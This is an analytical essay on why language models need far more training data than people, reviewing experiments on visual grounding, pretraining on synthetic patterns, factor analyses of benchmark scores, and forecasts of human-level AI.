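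The best evidence comes from games that rarely give rewards. Agent57, a program that rewarded itself for finding new situations, was the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second. Curiosity helped it find rewards that other programs missed, but it still learned far more slowly than a person. The essay adds that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to tune human drives, so engineers may have to use a lot of computation to find equivalents. Byrnes, who has studied reward functions in detail, also seems to doubt that they explain much of the gap. He attributes most of it to a form of model-based learning that nobody has discovered yet.

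### Systems that already have what is supposedly missing

Self-driving cars are the most obvious problem for the hypothesis. Waymo trains its driving software inside a learned world model that generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would record. Tesla does something similar with a model trained on its customers' video. Their software acts, practises in simulation and gets feedback, yet it still learns from far more driving than any teenager does. The small computer in the car may be part of the reason, but learning inside a world model has not been enough to match human data efficiency.

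Language models are also less passive than the hypothesis assumes. They learn some kind of world model in pretraining, though the essay argues that engineers can't easily use it to generate imagined practice. Writing out intermediate steps may partly make up for this, because it lets a model work through the consequences of an idea before it answers.

More importantly, today's models no longer learn only by prediction. In reinforcement learning, they write programs, run them and learn from the results, which is acting and testing in the sense the hypothesis requires. Sutskever has heard that companies now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The usual methods don't include a learned world model. However, one reader of the essay pointed out that a programming task hardly needs one, because running the program is more accurate than predicting what it would do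 and often takes less computation.

If lack of action were the main cause, models should learn new programming skills about as efficiently as people do. They are good at programming, but companies have given them an enormous amount of practice. Sutskever described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. The model can run the program repeatedly, so a lack of opportunity to test its fixes can't explain this failure.

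## What happens to the other limitations when one is repaired

Each candidate cause implies that a different repair should work. If models need so much text because they have never seen what the words describe, adding pictures to their training should let them learn language from less text. If they need it because they lack general assumptions about structure, training on structured but meaningless patterns should have the same effect. Researchers have tried both kinds of repair.

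| Repair | What else researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures added to 10 or 100 million words of text | Grammar, understanding, generalisation | No consistent change |
| Pictures paired with single words or full captions | Word meanings | Some gains with very little text, which disappear with more |
| Pictures tied to each word early in the network | Word meanings, prediction of ordinary text | Both improved slightly |
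| Captioned pictures in BabyLM's image-and-text track | Grammar, everyday knowledge, keeping track of objects | Grammar slightly worse, the others better |
| Video from young children's head cameras | Grammar and word use | Worse |
| Practice on cellular automata | Amount of text needed | Less in the first study; a later study found a benefit only in limited conditions |
| Practice on self-generated programs | Amount of training needed on images and sound | About a third less |

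In most of these tests the amount of text stayed the same, so a higher score means the model learned more from each word. But such a test is informative only if the repair works. If the pictures didn't teach a model what words refer to, an unchanged grammar score is not evidence about the value of grounding.

### Pictures added to a child's share of text

Pictures could reduce the need for text by showing what words refer to. A child who hears "ball" in the garden, in the bath and in a shop can work out that the word means the one thing present each time. A learner with only text has to infer the meaning from the surrounding words. Amariucai and Warstadt (2024), in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, tested whether pictures help a network learn language from less text.

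Earlier attempts to train language models with images had often made them worse at language. Amariucai and Warstadt suspected that the models forgot more complex sentences because researchers usually took a finished language model and trained it further on short, formulaic captions. So they trained a model on Wikipedia articles and their pictures from the start, and gave it text-only exercises throughout. They chose the FLAVA design because it was the only large image-and-text model with some earlier evidence that pictures had improved its performance on text alone.

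| Test and amount of text | No pictures | 40,000 pictures | 400,000 | 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 10 million words | 64.0 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Grammar, 100 million words | 71.3 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Understanding, 10 million words | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Understanding, 100 million words | 70.4 | 69.2 | 68.9 | 69.1 |

Ten times as much text raised the grammar score by about seven points, while adding pictures never raised it by more than 0.6. A third test measures whether a model relies more on grammatical rules than on superficial patterns. Every version scored below zero, which is worse than guessing. Adding pictures improved the score slightly in five of the six conditions and lowered it by a larger amount in the sixth.

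Amariucai and Warstadt had the resources for only one training run per condition, so differences this small may be due to chance. They leave open the possibility that vision explains part of the data gap, but think better methods would be needed to show it.

### Help with single words

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) found in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* that the benefit of visual grounding depends on how much text a model is trained on. They trained small networks on datasets of 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned pictures. Some networks received only the captions, and others received each picture with its full caption. A third group received each picture with the words of its caption one at a time, so they could learn a word only from the pictures it came with, not from the words around it.

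When trained on few captions, the networks that learned from pictures and single words were better than the text-only networks at judging how closely two words are related and at identifying features of things, such as that elephants are large. But they were worse at telling synonyms from antonyms and at identifying parts of speech, which is unsurprising, because a photograph of a dog doesn't show that "dog" is a noun. By 50 million tokens, the text-only networks had caught up or moved ahead even on the tasks where pictures had helped.

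Surprisingly, full captions didn't combine the advantages of both. One design did much worse with full captions than with single words, and another did little better than a network without pictures. The comparison may understate what pictures add, though, because captions describe what someone saw, so a text-only network trained on two million of them already gets a good deal of visual information.

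The same researchers then changed the method in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024). They used the pictures to train the transformer's first layer, because it has barely begun to mix a word with its context. That layer could look back at only the previous two tokens, and was trained to represent each word in a way that matched its own picture better than other pictures. The rest of the network learned to predict the next token as usual.

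This network beat the text-only one on word relatedness and features at every amount of data. When the researchers added 5 to 15 million tokens of ordinary text without pictures, it also predicted that kind of text better than the text-only network did. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was about 5% lower (for example, 95 instead of 100).

A 5% improvement in six-layer networks is modest, but Zhuang and colleagues achieved it with the same captioned pictures and vision network as in 2023, changing mainly how the pictures entered training. So when a model gains nothing from pictures, as in the earlier failures, the training method can be the reason.

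### Learning from a child's view

Parents don't describe what their child sees the way a caption describes a picture. A father putting on a child's shoes may be talking about lunch. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how closely speech matches what is in view in 863 hours of video from cameras on young children's heads. They used an existing model to score the match between each utterance and the picture at that moment, then shuffled the utterances and checked how much the scores changed. On their scale, 0 means the real pairs match no better than shuffled ones, and 1 is the maximum. The children's video scored 0.012, instructional videos 0.193 and captioned photographs 0.916.

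The researchers then trained two kinds of model on each collection, using similar amounts of data. One kind learned to match pictures with text and the other to write captions. The table shows how often the models correctly matched words or sentences with pictures. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| Video from children's head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
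| Video from adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

These scores look strikingly poor beside how much children learn from seeing and hearing, though the comparison is a little unfair. By LeCun's estimate, 863 hours of video is only about a twentieth of the time a four-year-old has been awake, and a camera doesn't record what a child feels when touching something. Lin and colleagues suggest that future models may need to use clues such as pointing and the direction of a parent's gaze, and to connect words with the effects of actions.

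However, too few hours can't be the whole explanation. Studies cited by Zhuang and colleagues found that babies know the meanings of several common words at six months, when they have been awake for perhaps 2,000 hours.

The models trained on children's video can't show whether grounding helps with language, because they hardly became grounded. Lin and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they gave a growing share of the photographs the wrong captions. When all the captions were wrong, the matching model was at chance on the grounding test. When three-quarters were wrong, it scored 61.2%, about 70% of the way from chance to its best score. The model could therefore learn from very noisy data, as long as some pairs were right.

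The models at the two extremes of this test were trained on the same pictures and text. They differed only in whether the captions matched the pictures, so the test separates the effect of grounding from the effect of having more data.

| Captions | Matching model, grounding | Matching model, language | Captioning model, grounding | Captioning model, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with pictures | – | 76.2 | – | 65.1 |
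| All wrong | 48.8 | 75.3 | 49.4 | 56.1 |
| All correct | 66.5 | 76.4 | 61.9 | 58.1 |

Correct captions raised the matching model's grounding score by almost 18 points and its language score by about one. They raised the captioning model's grounding score by more than 12 points and its language score by two, though the language gain is within the variation between training runs. The captioning model was much worse at language when trained with pictures than without them, whether or not the captions were correct.

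In this case the repair partly worked, and the models' command of language hardly changed. This is better evidence against a link between grounding and data efficiency than any of the tests in which the repair may have failed, but it is limited to small models, still images and two training methods.

A supporter of grounding can argue that a better method would have found the benefit, and the 2024 result shows that this is sometimes true. Present methods probably fail to use some of what pictures offer, but they would have to miss nearly all of it for a lack of pictures to explain much of the data gap. Even the successful method gained only a few per cent, while the smallest estimate of the gap is 58,000-fold. The example of people born blind already counted against vision as the main explanation, and Zhuang and colleagues add that blind people acquire rich meanings even for words about sight.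 None of these experiments tested touch, movement or conversation.

### New combinations of words and pictures

Pictures might help with recombination even if they don't reduce the need for text. BabyLM's image-and-text track includes a relevant test, Winoground. One of its items has a picture of someone painting a white wall red and another of someone painting a red wall white. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, and the model has to choose the caption that fits each picture. Recognising a wall, some paint and two colours isn't enough, because both captions include all of these.

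The organisers' two baseline models scored 51.6% and 55.5% in 2024, and 54.8% and 56.2% in 2025, where guessing would score 50%. Small models that have learned from pictures can therefore still be very poor at using the order of familiar words. The robot controllers that Xie and Alanwar tested had a similar weakness. They had a camera and an arm but still didn't follow a new instruction in a familiar scene.

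*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil, 2025) describes two models developed for the 2025 track, one with pictures and one without. Their best scores on the main grammar test were 73.8 for the picture model and 74.8 for the text-only model. The picture model was clearly better on everyday knowledge and at keeping track of objects. But it had also trained on the pictures' captions, which weren't in the text-only data, and Takmaz and colleagues suggest that these could have helped. If so, the improvement came from extra text and not from grounding.

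They then tried to recover the lost grammar by averaging the two models. Both had started training with the same random connections, so every connection in one had a counterpart in the other:

merged connection = 0.3 × text-only connection + 0.7 × picture connection

Merging takes a weighted average of each connection's strength in the two models, with a weight of 0.3 on the text-only model and 0.7 on the picture model. A connection with a strength of 0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second gets 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32. Late in training, when the picture model's grammar was getting worse, merging preserved more of its language skills without much loss on Winoground. The two kinds of training therefore seem to interfere with each other, and better engineering may reduce the loss of language skills from adding pictures.

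The picture model beat the organisers' best baseline score of 72.2 on the main grammar test but did poorly on some of the other tests. It is therefore only a partial exception to the organisers' conclusion that no image-and-text entry had beaten the baselines.

### Practice on patterns without meaning

The other kind of repair gives models structure but no grounding. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moving patterns generated by cellular automata before training them on any text. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells all change together, step by step, according to one rule. The grids were 12 by 12, with each cell in one of ten states. A small network with random connections determined each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours.

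Each sequence of grids followed a new rule, so memorising one rule didn't help with the next sequence. The model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids and use it to predict the later ones, much as Lake and Baroni's network had to work out the meanings of invented words in each new episode. Lee and colleagues also discarded any sequence that a file-compression program could shrink to less than half its size, because it was too predictable for the model to learn much from it.

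The models trained first on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on text. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, trained on 98 billion tokens of text, but after about 61 billion it had already matched the final perplexity of a model trained only on text. Across web text, mathematics and code, the models learned 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than models trained only on text, and their final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower. Training first on the patterns even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

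If this holds up, some of the text that models need teaches them only how to find patterns, which they could learn without any contact with the world. Missing assumptions would explain this more easily than missing grounding. But closing the data gap, even by the smallest estimate, would take about 23 separate 1.6-fold savings multiplied together.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that the benefit depends on the size of the random numbers used to fill a network before training. With the original sizes, practice on automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. When they used much smaller numbers for the starting representations of tokens, the model without practice improved by 9.0% and the advantage of practice disappeared. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from compensating for a poor starting point.

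They also tested whether the practice was worth the computation it used. Besides automata, they tried sequences of correctly nested brackets, such as ([()][]), and an artificial task of looking up names. With the same total computation, models that practised on any of these predicted text no better than models trained only on text. This was true even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the models had to train on them repeatedly.

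The one exception was when the practice was added without taking computation away from text. Automata and brackets then both helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. A child hears close to 50 to 100 million tokens, so the practice helped at the scale most relevant to comparisons with people. The benefit may have disappeared because a model with enough text can learn the same structure from the text itself.

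Once the models moved on to text, they began to forget how to predict the practice patterns. Stern and colleagues prevented this by mixing 5% of the patterns into every batch of training data, but the models' predictions of text didn't reliably improve. The disagreement with Lee and colleagues isn't fully settled, because they found that the benefit grew as models increased from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, and Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million.

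### Programs a model writes for itself

Lee and colleagues chose the patterns themselves, but in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) had a network choose them. This network, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a second network, the learner, tries to predict their output. Both networks start with random connections.

The researchers couldn't simply reward the generator for outputs that were hard to predict, because it could earn that reward by printing random numbers. They used a measure of whether a sequence continues what the learner has been learning. Apart from a scaling factor for each connection, it is

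reward = |g · d|

Here g is the direction in which an error on the new sequence pulls the learner's connections, and d is how those connections have changed over the second half of training so far. Suppose a learner has only two connections and d is (2, 1). A sequence with g = (3, 0) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. A sequence that pulls in an unrelated direction, such as (1, −2), scores 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. A sequence the learner has already mastered also scores close to 0, because it hardly pulls on the connections.

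Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that print the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5) and the powers of three. The researchers found neither kind of sequence in the output of 164 million randomly chosen programs. The learner's predictions of text, pictures, music and speech also improved steadily with more self-play, although it had trained on none of these. It learned to infer simple rules, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples.

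Cowsik and colleagues tested data efficiency by training the learner on natural data and comparing it with an otherwise identical network that started from random connections.

| Natural data | Tokens processed after self-play | Tokens processed from a random start | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 421 million | 588 million | 28% |
| Sound | 320 million | 496 million | 35% |

These figures include repeated passes over the same data. Each collection contained only about 150 million tokens, and both networks went through it several times. The learner therefore needed fewer passes, but this doesn't show that it could have managed with a smaller collection. Its advantage was also much smaller by the end of training, and the comparison excludes the computation used in self-play. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

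The study also proposes an explanation that bears on the common-cause question. It splits the data term of the Chinchilla scaling law in two:

L = E + A/N^a + B/F^b + C/S^c

Self-play gives a model more information about patterns that recur everywhere, such as repetition and nesting, but no more information about this particular world, such as the fact that coconuts grow on palms. Cowsik and colleagues accept that such facts have to come from contact with the world.

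The equation is an interpretation that fits their results, but they have not tested it separately. If it is right, a model needs data for at least two reasons, and removing one leaves the other in place. Pictures would mostly add to F, and practice on patterns would mostly add to S, which would help explain why each repair has saved only a limited amount of data.

### From saving data to recombining better

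If the limitations share a cause, a model that learns from less data because that cause has been removed should also be better at recombining familiar parts. The studies of practice on patterns provide only indirect evidence for this. Lee and colleagues found that practice on automata raised a model's success on school mathematics problems from 36.6% to 37.9% when it had 32 attempts at each. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Stern and colleagues found that scores for grammar and a broad set of other skills mostly didn't change. These tests don't hold out particular combinations of familiar parts, so a higher score could come from better recombination or from a better language model overall.

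A more direct test would use 50 or 100 million tokens of text, the conditions in which Stern and colleagues still found a benefit. After the practice, researchers could train the model on sentences in which certain nouns appear only as subjects, then test it on sentences in which those nouns are objects. If the practice saves data by teaching the model to treat words as separable parts, the model should make fewer mistakes than one trained on the same text without the practice. If the practice only gives training a better start, the two models should make about the same number of mistakes once they predict ordinary text equally well.

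Experiments that start by repairing recombination have clearer results. Recombination and data efficiency improved together in Brady and colleagues' experiment with animals and backgrounds and in the game-playing program EMPA, and neither program needed better grounding first. But the two gains are partly the same improvement measured twice, as with the toy language. The results would show more than that only if the programs also learned the individual parts from fewer examples.

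## Whether the limitations rise and fall together across models and people

If the three limitations share a cause, a model that is less limited in one should usually be less limited in the others. Leaderboards list scores for thousands of language models, so researchers can look for this pattern without having to fix any of the limitations.

### What a factor analysis measures

Researchers use factor analysis to find a few hidden dimensions that could account for the correlations among many test scores. Suppose 100 models take five tests, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the rest. A single number for each model, a weighted average of its five scores, then captures most of the differences between them. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that this first dimension explains is

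(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The first dimension explains 20% of the variance in five unrelated tests and 90% in five tests that all correlate with each other at 0.875. A strong first dimension is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation, and it doesn't explain why the tests correlate.

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have argued about why ever since. Spearman proposed a single general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies this debate to language models and lists some alternatives. Godfrey Thomson thought each test draws on many small skills and that tests correlate because they share some of them. If two tests each draw equally on six independent skills and have four in common, their scores correlate at 4/6, or 0.67, without any general ability. Other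 psychologists think abilities help one another grow, which is closer to a causal chain than to a common cause. All three accounts can explain the same strong first dimension.

### One strong dimension, but of what?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) identified three dimensions of ability across language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of text. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. A single deficit behind every ability wouldn't easily produce that pattern. But the analysis covered only 29 models, and the three dimensions fitted the data poorly.

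Analyses of larger samples of models usually find one dominant dimension. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cut a list of 3,862 models to 591, mostly by removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between test scores was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern in models that had only been pretrained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also found a similar pattern.

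| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three dimensions together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the first |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first, about 97% by three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by the first |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the tests have in common, by the first |
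| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first |

These percentages come from different tests and slightly different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

The tests barely measure two of the three limitations. Ilić and Gignac point out that none of their 12 tests covers spatial ability. The closest to a physical task is a written question about what happens next in an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog. Kearns's tasks include keeping track of objects that change places, but these are also presented only in words, and no model in these studies was asked to control a robot.

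No one measured data efficiency either. Burnell and colleagues recorded how much text the models they studied had trained on where they could find out, but the amounts ranged only from 180 to 400 billion tokens. When all the models have trained on similar amounts, a higher score also means more skill per token, so ability and data efficiency are nearly the same measurement. To separate them, researchers would have to count how many examples each trained model needs to learn something new.

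In data that include vision tests, the research institute Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for tests from the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large dimension and a second of borderline significance, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that scored high on the second dimension were good at carrying out tasks as agents but worse at vision and mathematics.

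This is a weak hint that visual skill varies partly on its own. It doesn't show that improving one skill harms another. The method makes the second dimension independent of the first, so if the first gives every test a positive weight, the second has to give some tests positive weights and others negative ones.

### How computation alone can produce the correlation

Larger training runs improve almost every score, and that alone can make unrelated abilities correlate. Suppose twelve models come from training runs of three sizes, and each tenfold increase in computation adds 20 points to both scores below. Each model also scores 5 points above or below the average for its size on each ability, and the reasons for one ability are unrelated to the reasons for the other.

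| Computation | Recombination scores of four models | Their scores on physical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 35, 35, 25, 25 | 45, 35, 45, 35 |
| 10 units | 55, 55, 45, 45 | 65, 55, 65, 55 |
| 100 units | 75, 75, 65, 65 | 85, 75, 85, 75 |

Within each row, a model that is good at recombination for its size is as likely to be bad at physical questions as good at them, so the correlation is zero. But across all twelve models the correlation is 0.91, and the first dimension explains 96% of the variation.

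To expose this, a researcher would subtract the score expected for each model's computation from its actual score, then correlate the differences. That requires knowing how each score rises with computation and how much computation each model used, which the leading companies rarely publish. It also requires comparing models with similar training data. Otherwise, a company that bought practice material for both abilities would make the scores correlate again.

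Real models behave much like the invented ones. Ruan and colleagues estimated training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. Within a family of models built in the same way, the first dimension rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same amount of computation, and those differences are more informative about a common cause than the overall trend.

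Kearns came closest to the necessary control by subtracting from each model's score the score expected for its number of parameters. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. The remaining 0.48 could reflect a shared ability, but it could also reflect differences in computation, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. The leaderboard's thousands of models also share only 64 basic designs, so they are far from independent.

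Even the number of dimensions depends on how researchers express the scores. Kearns rescaled them so that a gain near 100% counted for more than the same gain in the middle of the range, and also included model size in the analysis. Three dimensions then replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling probably caused most of the change, although Kearns presents the dominant dimension as a stand-in for size.

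Release dates cause a similar problem because, as Epoch AI warns, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Krakauer therefore analysed each period's models separately, using four tests. The first dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards.

Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised once companies began training them to reason at length. That may be right, but four models are too few to confirm it, as Krakauer accepts. The newer models also scored near the maximum on some tests, so those scores have little variation to correlate.

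### Higher scores without better data efficiency

Another test is whether the limitations eased together as models improved. Scores on unfamiliar puzzles such as ARC-AGI rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. But in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that models have become much more data-efficient in training over the last few years. If he is right, generalisation improved while data efficiency stayed much the same.

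Patel attributes most of the progress to more and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as a source of data, because the model's successful attempts become training examples. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding, so the company first pays experts for examples. The model's scores rise because fewer tasks are out-of-distribution, even if it needs as many examples of each task as before.

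Patel's evidence includes a finding by Epoch AI that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Rivals can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but they can't see how its developers trained it. He infers that data matter more than methods, since otherwise catching up would be harder. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs, and a leading model's answers may pass on some of the benefit of its better training.

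Estimates of algorithmic progress don't by themselves contradict Patel, because they measure reductions in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, not in the data needed. Suppose a new method matches the score of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, using half the computation. The new model might have 50 billion parameters and train on the same 2 trillion tokens, which would make it no more data-efficient. Or it might have 100 billion parameters and need only 1 trillion tokens. Both would count as the same algorithmic progress, but only the second would contradict Patel. Some of the measured progress may also come from better-chosen text.

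The BabyLM challenge is a more direct test because it fixes the number of words models train on. In 2025 the organisers mentioned gains at the smaller of its two word limits but none at the larger. This fits Patel's account, although the entries were small models built by research teams with modest budgets. The companies that train the largest models have had little reason to use less text, so slow progress in their models' data efficiency wouldn't show that it is especially hard to improve.

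If poor recombination were the main reason models need so much data, their data needs should have clearly fallen as their puzzle scores rose. Patel sees no such fall. Either poor recombination is a minor cause of the data gap, or models raised their scores by practising on similar puzzles without getting much better at recombination generally, and the scores alone don't show which.

The earlier ARC-AGI puzzles also complicate calling this a dissociation. They give so few examples that a higher score on them is an improvement in data efficiency too, though in learning from a prompt rather than in training.

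### Learning from a prompt and learning in training

Examples in a prompt change a model's internal activity but normally not its connections, so their effect is temporary. Training changes the connections, usually by a small amount for each example, and the change lasts.

Lake and Baroni's network learned a new invented language from only 14 examples in its prompt, which makes it look as efficient as a person. But it had first practised on 100,000 invented languages, far more than anyone meets, and by that count it looks extremely inefficient. Both counts are correct, because the slow learning during practice produced the network's ability to learn quickly from the prompt.

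People's quick learning also depends on years of earlier experience, so it is fairer to compare a pretrained model with an educated adult. Even then, the result depends on the kind of learning being compared, because the model can quickly use a new notation from its prompt but be slow to acquire a lasting skill.

An experiment could measure a model's data efficiency in training and in the prompt on the same task. Researchers would invent a notation, put ten worked examples in the model's prompt and test the model. They would then train a second copy on worked examples and test it without any in its prompt. If the second copy needed 10,000 examples to do as well, the model would be 1,000 times less efficient in training than in the prompt, a difference that a single figure for its data efficiency would not show.

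How well a model can recombine what it knows also depends partly on whether the information came from its prompt or from training. A model can usually reverse a fact that is in its prompt but may fail to reverse one it learned in training. So models tend to use what they learn from a few examples more flexibly than what they need many examples to learn, which tends to stay tied to its original form. Separate copies of a concept would explain this pattern better than missing assumptions would.

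Putting information in a prompt makes it easier for a model to recombine, but doesn't guarantee that the model will find the right parts. Xu and colleagues gave o3-mini all 16 examples of each puzzle in the prompt, and it still missed the structure when the layout was unfamiliar.

### People who receive less sensory data

People born blind offer a natural test of whether learning depends on large amounts of sensory data. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates from the 1980s that put vision at 10 million bits a second, touch at 1 million, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. On these figures, a person without sight receives about 11% of the usual sensory data, and a person without sight or hearing about 10%. Such estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten, and another rough estimate puts vision's share above 99%, but on either estimate someone born blind receives far less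 data than a sighted person.

Yet people born blind can reason, and they learn language and a good deal about how things look. According to studies that Xie and Alanwar review, blind people's judgements of the shape, size and texture of animals largely agree with those of sighted people. The two groups differ most on colour, but blind and sighted adults have the same understanding of why objects have the colours they do. Language models can also recover part of this visual knowledge from text.

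Neither a blind person nor a text-only model can see, but the model still needs far more data to learn language, so something other than sight must account for most of the difference.

Deaf children in Nicaragua had no established language to learn from. When a school for them expanded, they brought the gestures they used at home and, within two cohorts of pupils, turned them into a sign language with hierarchical structure. The innovations came from children who joined before about age ten. These children added structure that their data didn't contain, which suggests that people bring strong inductive biases to language. Those biases don't replace experience entirely, since adults who had learned only the early form of the language did worse at reasoning about other people's false beliefs.

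A supporter of grounding can reply that all of these people still have contact with the world. Someone who is both blind and deaf can feel a cup, drop it and notice that it has gone. By the figures above, touch supplies about nine-tenths of their remaining sensory data. Touch can also partly replace sight. In one experiment, blind volunteers learned to see through a camera that projected its image onto the skin of their backs. Many deafblind people also have some sight or hearing, or lost these senses after infancy, so they are not a clean test of learning without either sense.

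This reply seems right. Nobody grows up with language but without touch or movement, so studying people can't show what learning without any grounding would be like.

Brain injuries separate some other abilities more clearly. Xie and Alanwar describe three men who had largely lost the use of grammar after damage to the left side of the brain but could still carry out arithmetic procedures. Both abilities involve combining familiar parts according to rules, so people don't seem to rely on a single mechanism for recombination in every subject. But the men had learned arithmetic before their injuries, so their case can't show whether they could have learned it without grammar.

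## What each answer implies for forecasts and research priorities

The number of causes affects how soon the first improvement is likely to come and how long the last limitation will remain. The illustration below uses invented figures.

Suppose a research team has a 15% chance each year of removing the cause it is working on. If the three limitations share one cause and one team works on it, the chance that the cause is still there after t years is 0.85^t. This falls to a half when

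t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.85 ≈ 4.3

so the median wait is about 4.3 years. With three separate causes and a team on each, the chance that no team has succeeded is 0.85^(3t), which falls to a half after only 1.4 years. The chance that all three have succeeded is (1 − 0.85^t)³, which doesn't reach a half until 9.7 years. Compared with three separate causes, a common cause therefore means a later first gain but an earlier complete one.

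| Situation | Median wait for the first gain | Median wait until all three limitations ease |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause, one team | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| One common cause, three teams | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Three separate causes, three teams | 1.4 years | 9.7 years |
| Three separate causes, one team | 4.3 years | 16.5 years |
| Causal chain, one team on each limitation | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |

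The table also shows that the comparison depends on assuming three times as many researchers when the causes are separate. With equal numbers of teams, a common cause never delays the first gain. That result optimistically assumes that three teams working on one problem all try different ideas.

A single team facing three causes works on them one at a time, moving on when it solves one. Three teams would take just as long to reach each solution if each needed the previous team's discovery before it could start.

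If the three limitations form a causal chain, the first produces the second, and the second produces the third. Solving the first would therefore ease the other two. The first gain would come earlier, though, because a team can ease a later limitation directly.

The assumed 15% annual chance of success matters more than anything in the table. At 5% a year, one team would need 13.5 years to solve a single common cause, longer than three teams would need to solve three separate causes at 15%. Nobody knows the true rate for a discovery that hasn't been made, and much of the disagreement between forecasters comes from their different guesses about it.

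### Forecasts and the premises behind them

Steven Byrnes, who doubted that any existing program could learn to drive as a teenager does, thinks AI needs more data than people do because nobody has found the brain's way of learning. In 2025 he predicted that language models would never match people at open-ended projects, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expected a different kind of AI to do so, probably in 5 to 25 years. He thinks that once this kind of AI shows any promise, it could far surpass people within two years, with no more than about 30 person-years of further work.

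His main premise is that the brain's learning method is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times, and only about 25,000 genes specify it and the rest of the body. With this same design, people invented farming and rockets without further evolution. This is a good argument that one general method can learn almost anything, but a weaker one that machines lack a single ingredient, because a design that fits in the genome could still combine a dozen mechanisms that machines lack.

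Byrnes also guesses that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He says he bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, not on the data gap. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in a good gaming card's memory. One of his readers allowed a byte for each synapse and got 100 terabytes, 8,000 times as much. The three limitations could therefore share a cause without human-level AI being cheap to train.

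Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same gap but lists six unsolved problems: generalisation, data efficiency, reliability, learning from video, learning continually after training, and planning at several levels of detail (making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen). Bouchard thinks human-level AI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that nobody can say whether it is 30 or 120 years away.

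This forecast assumes that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems and that people will have to solve them without much help from AI. The length of the list matters less than it seems. In the example above, addressing six separate causes with a team on each would take 13.6 years, only about four years longer than addressing three.

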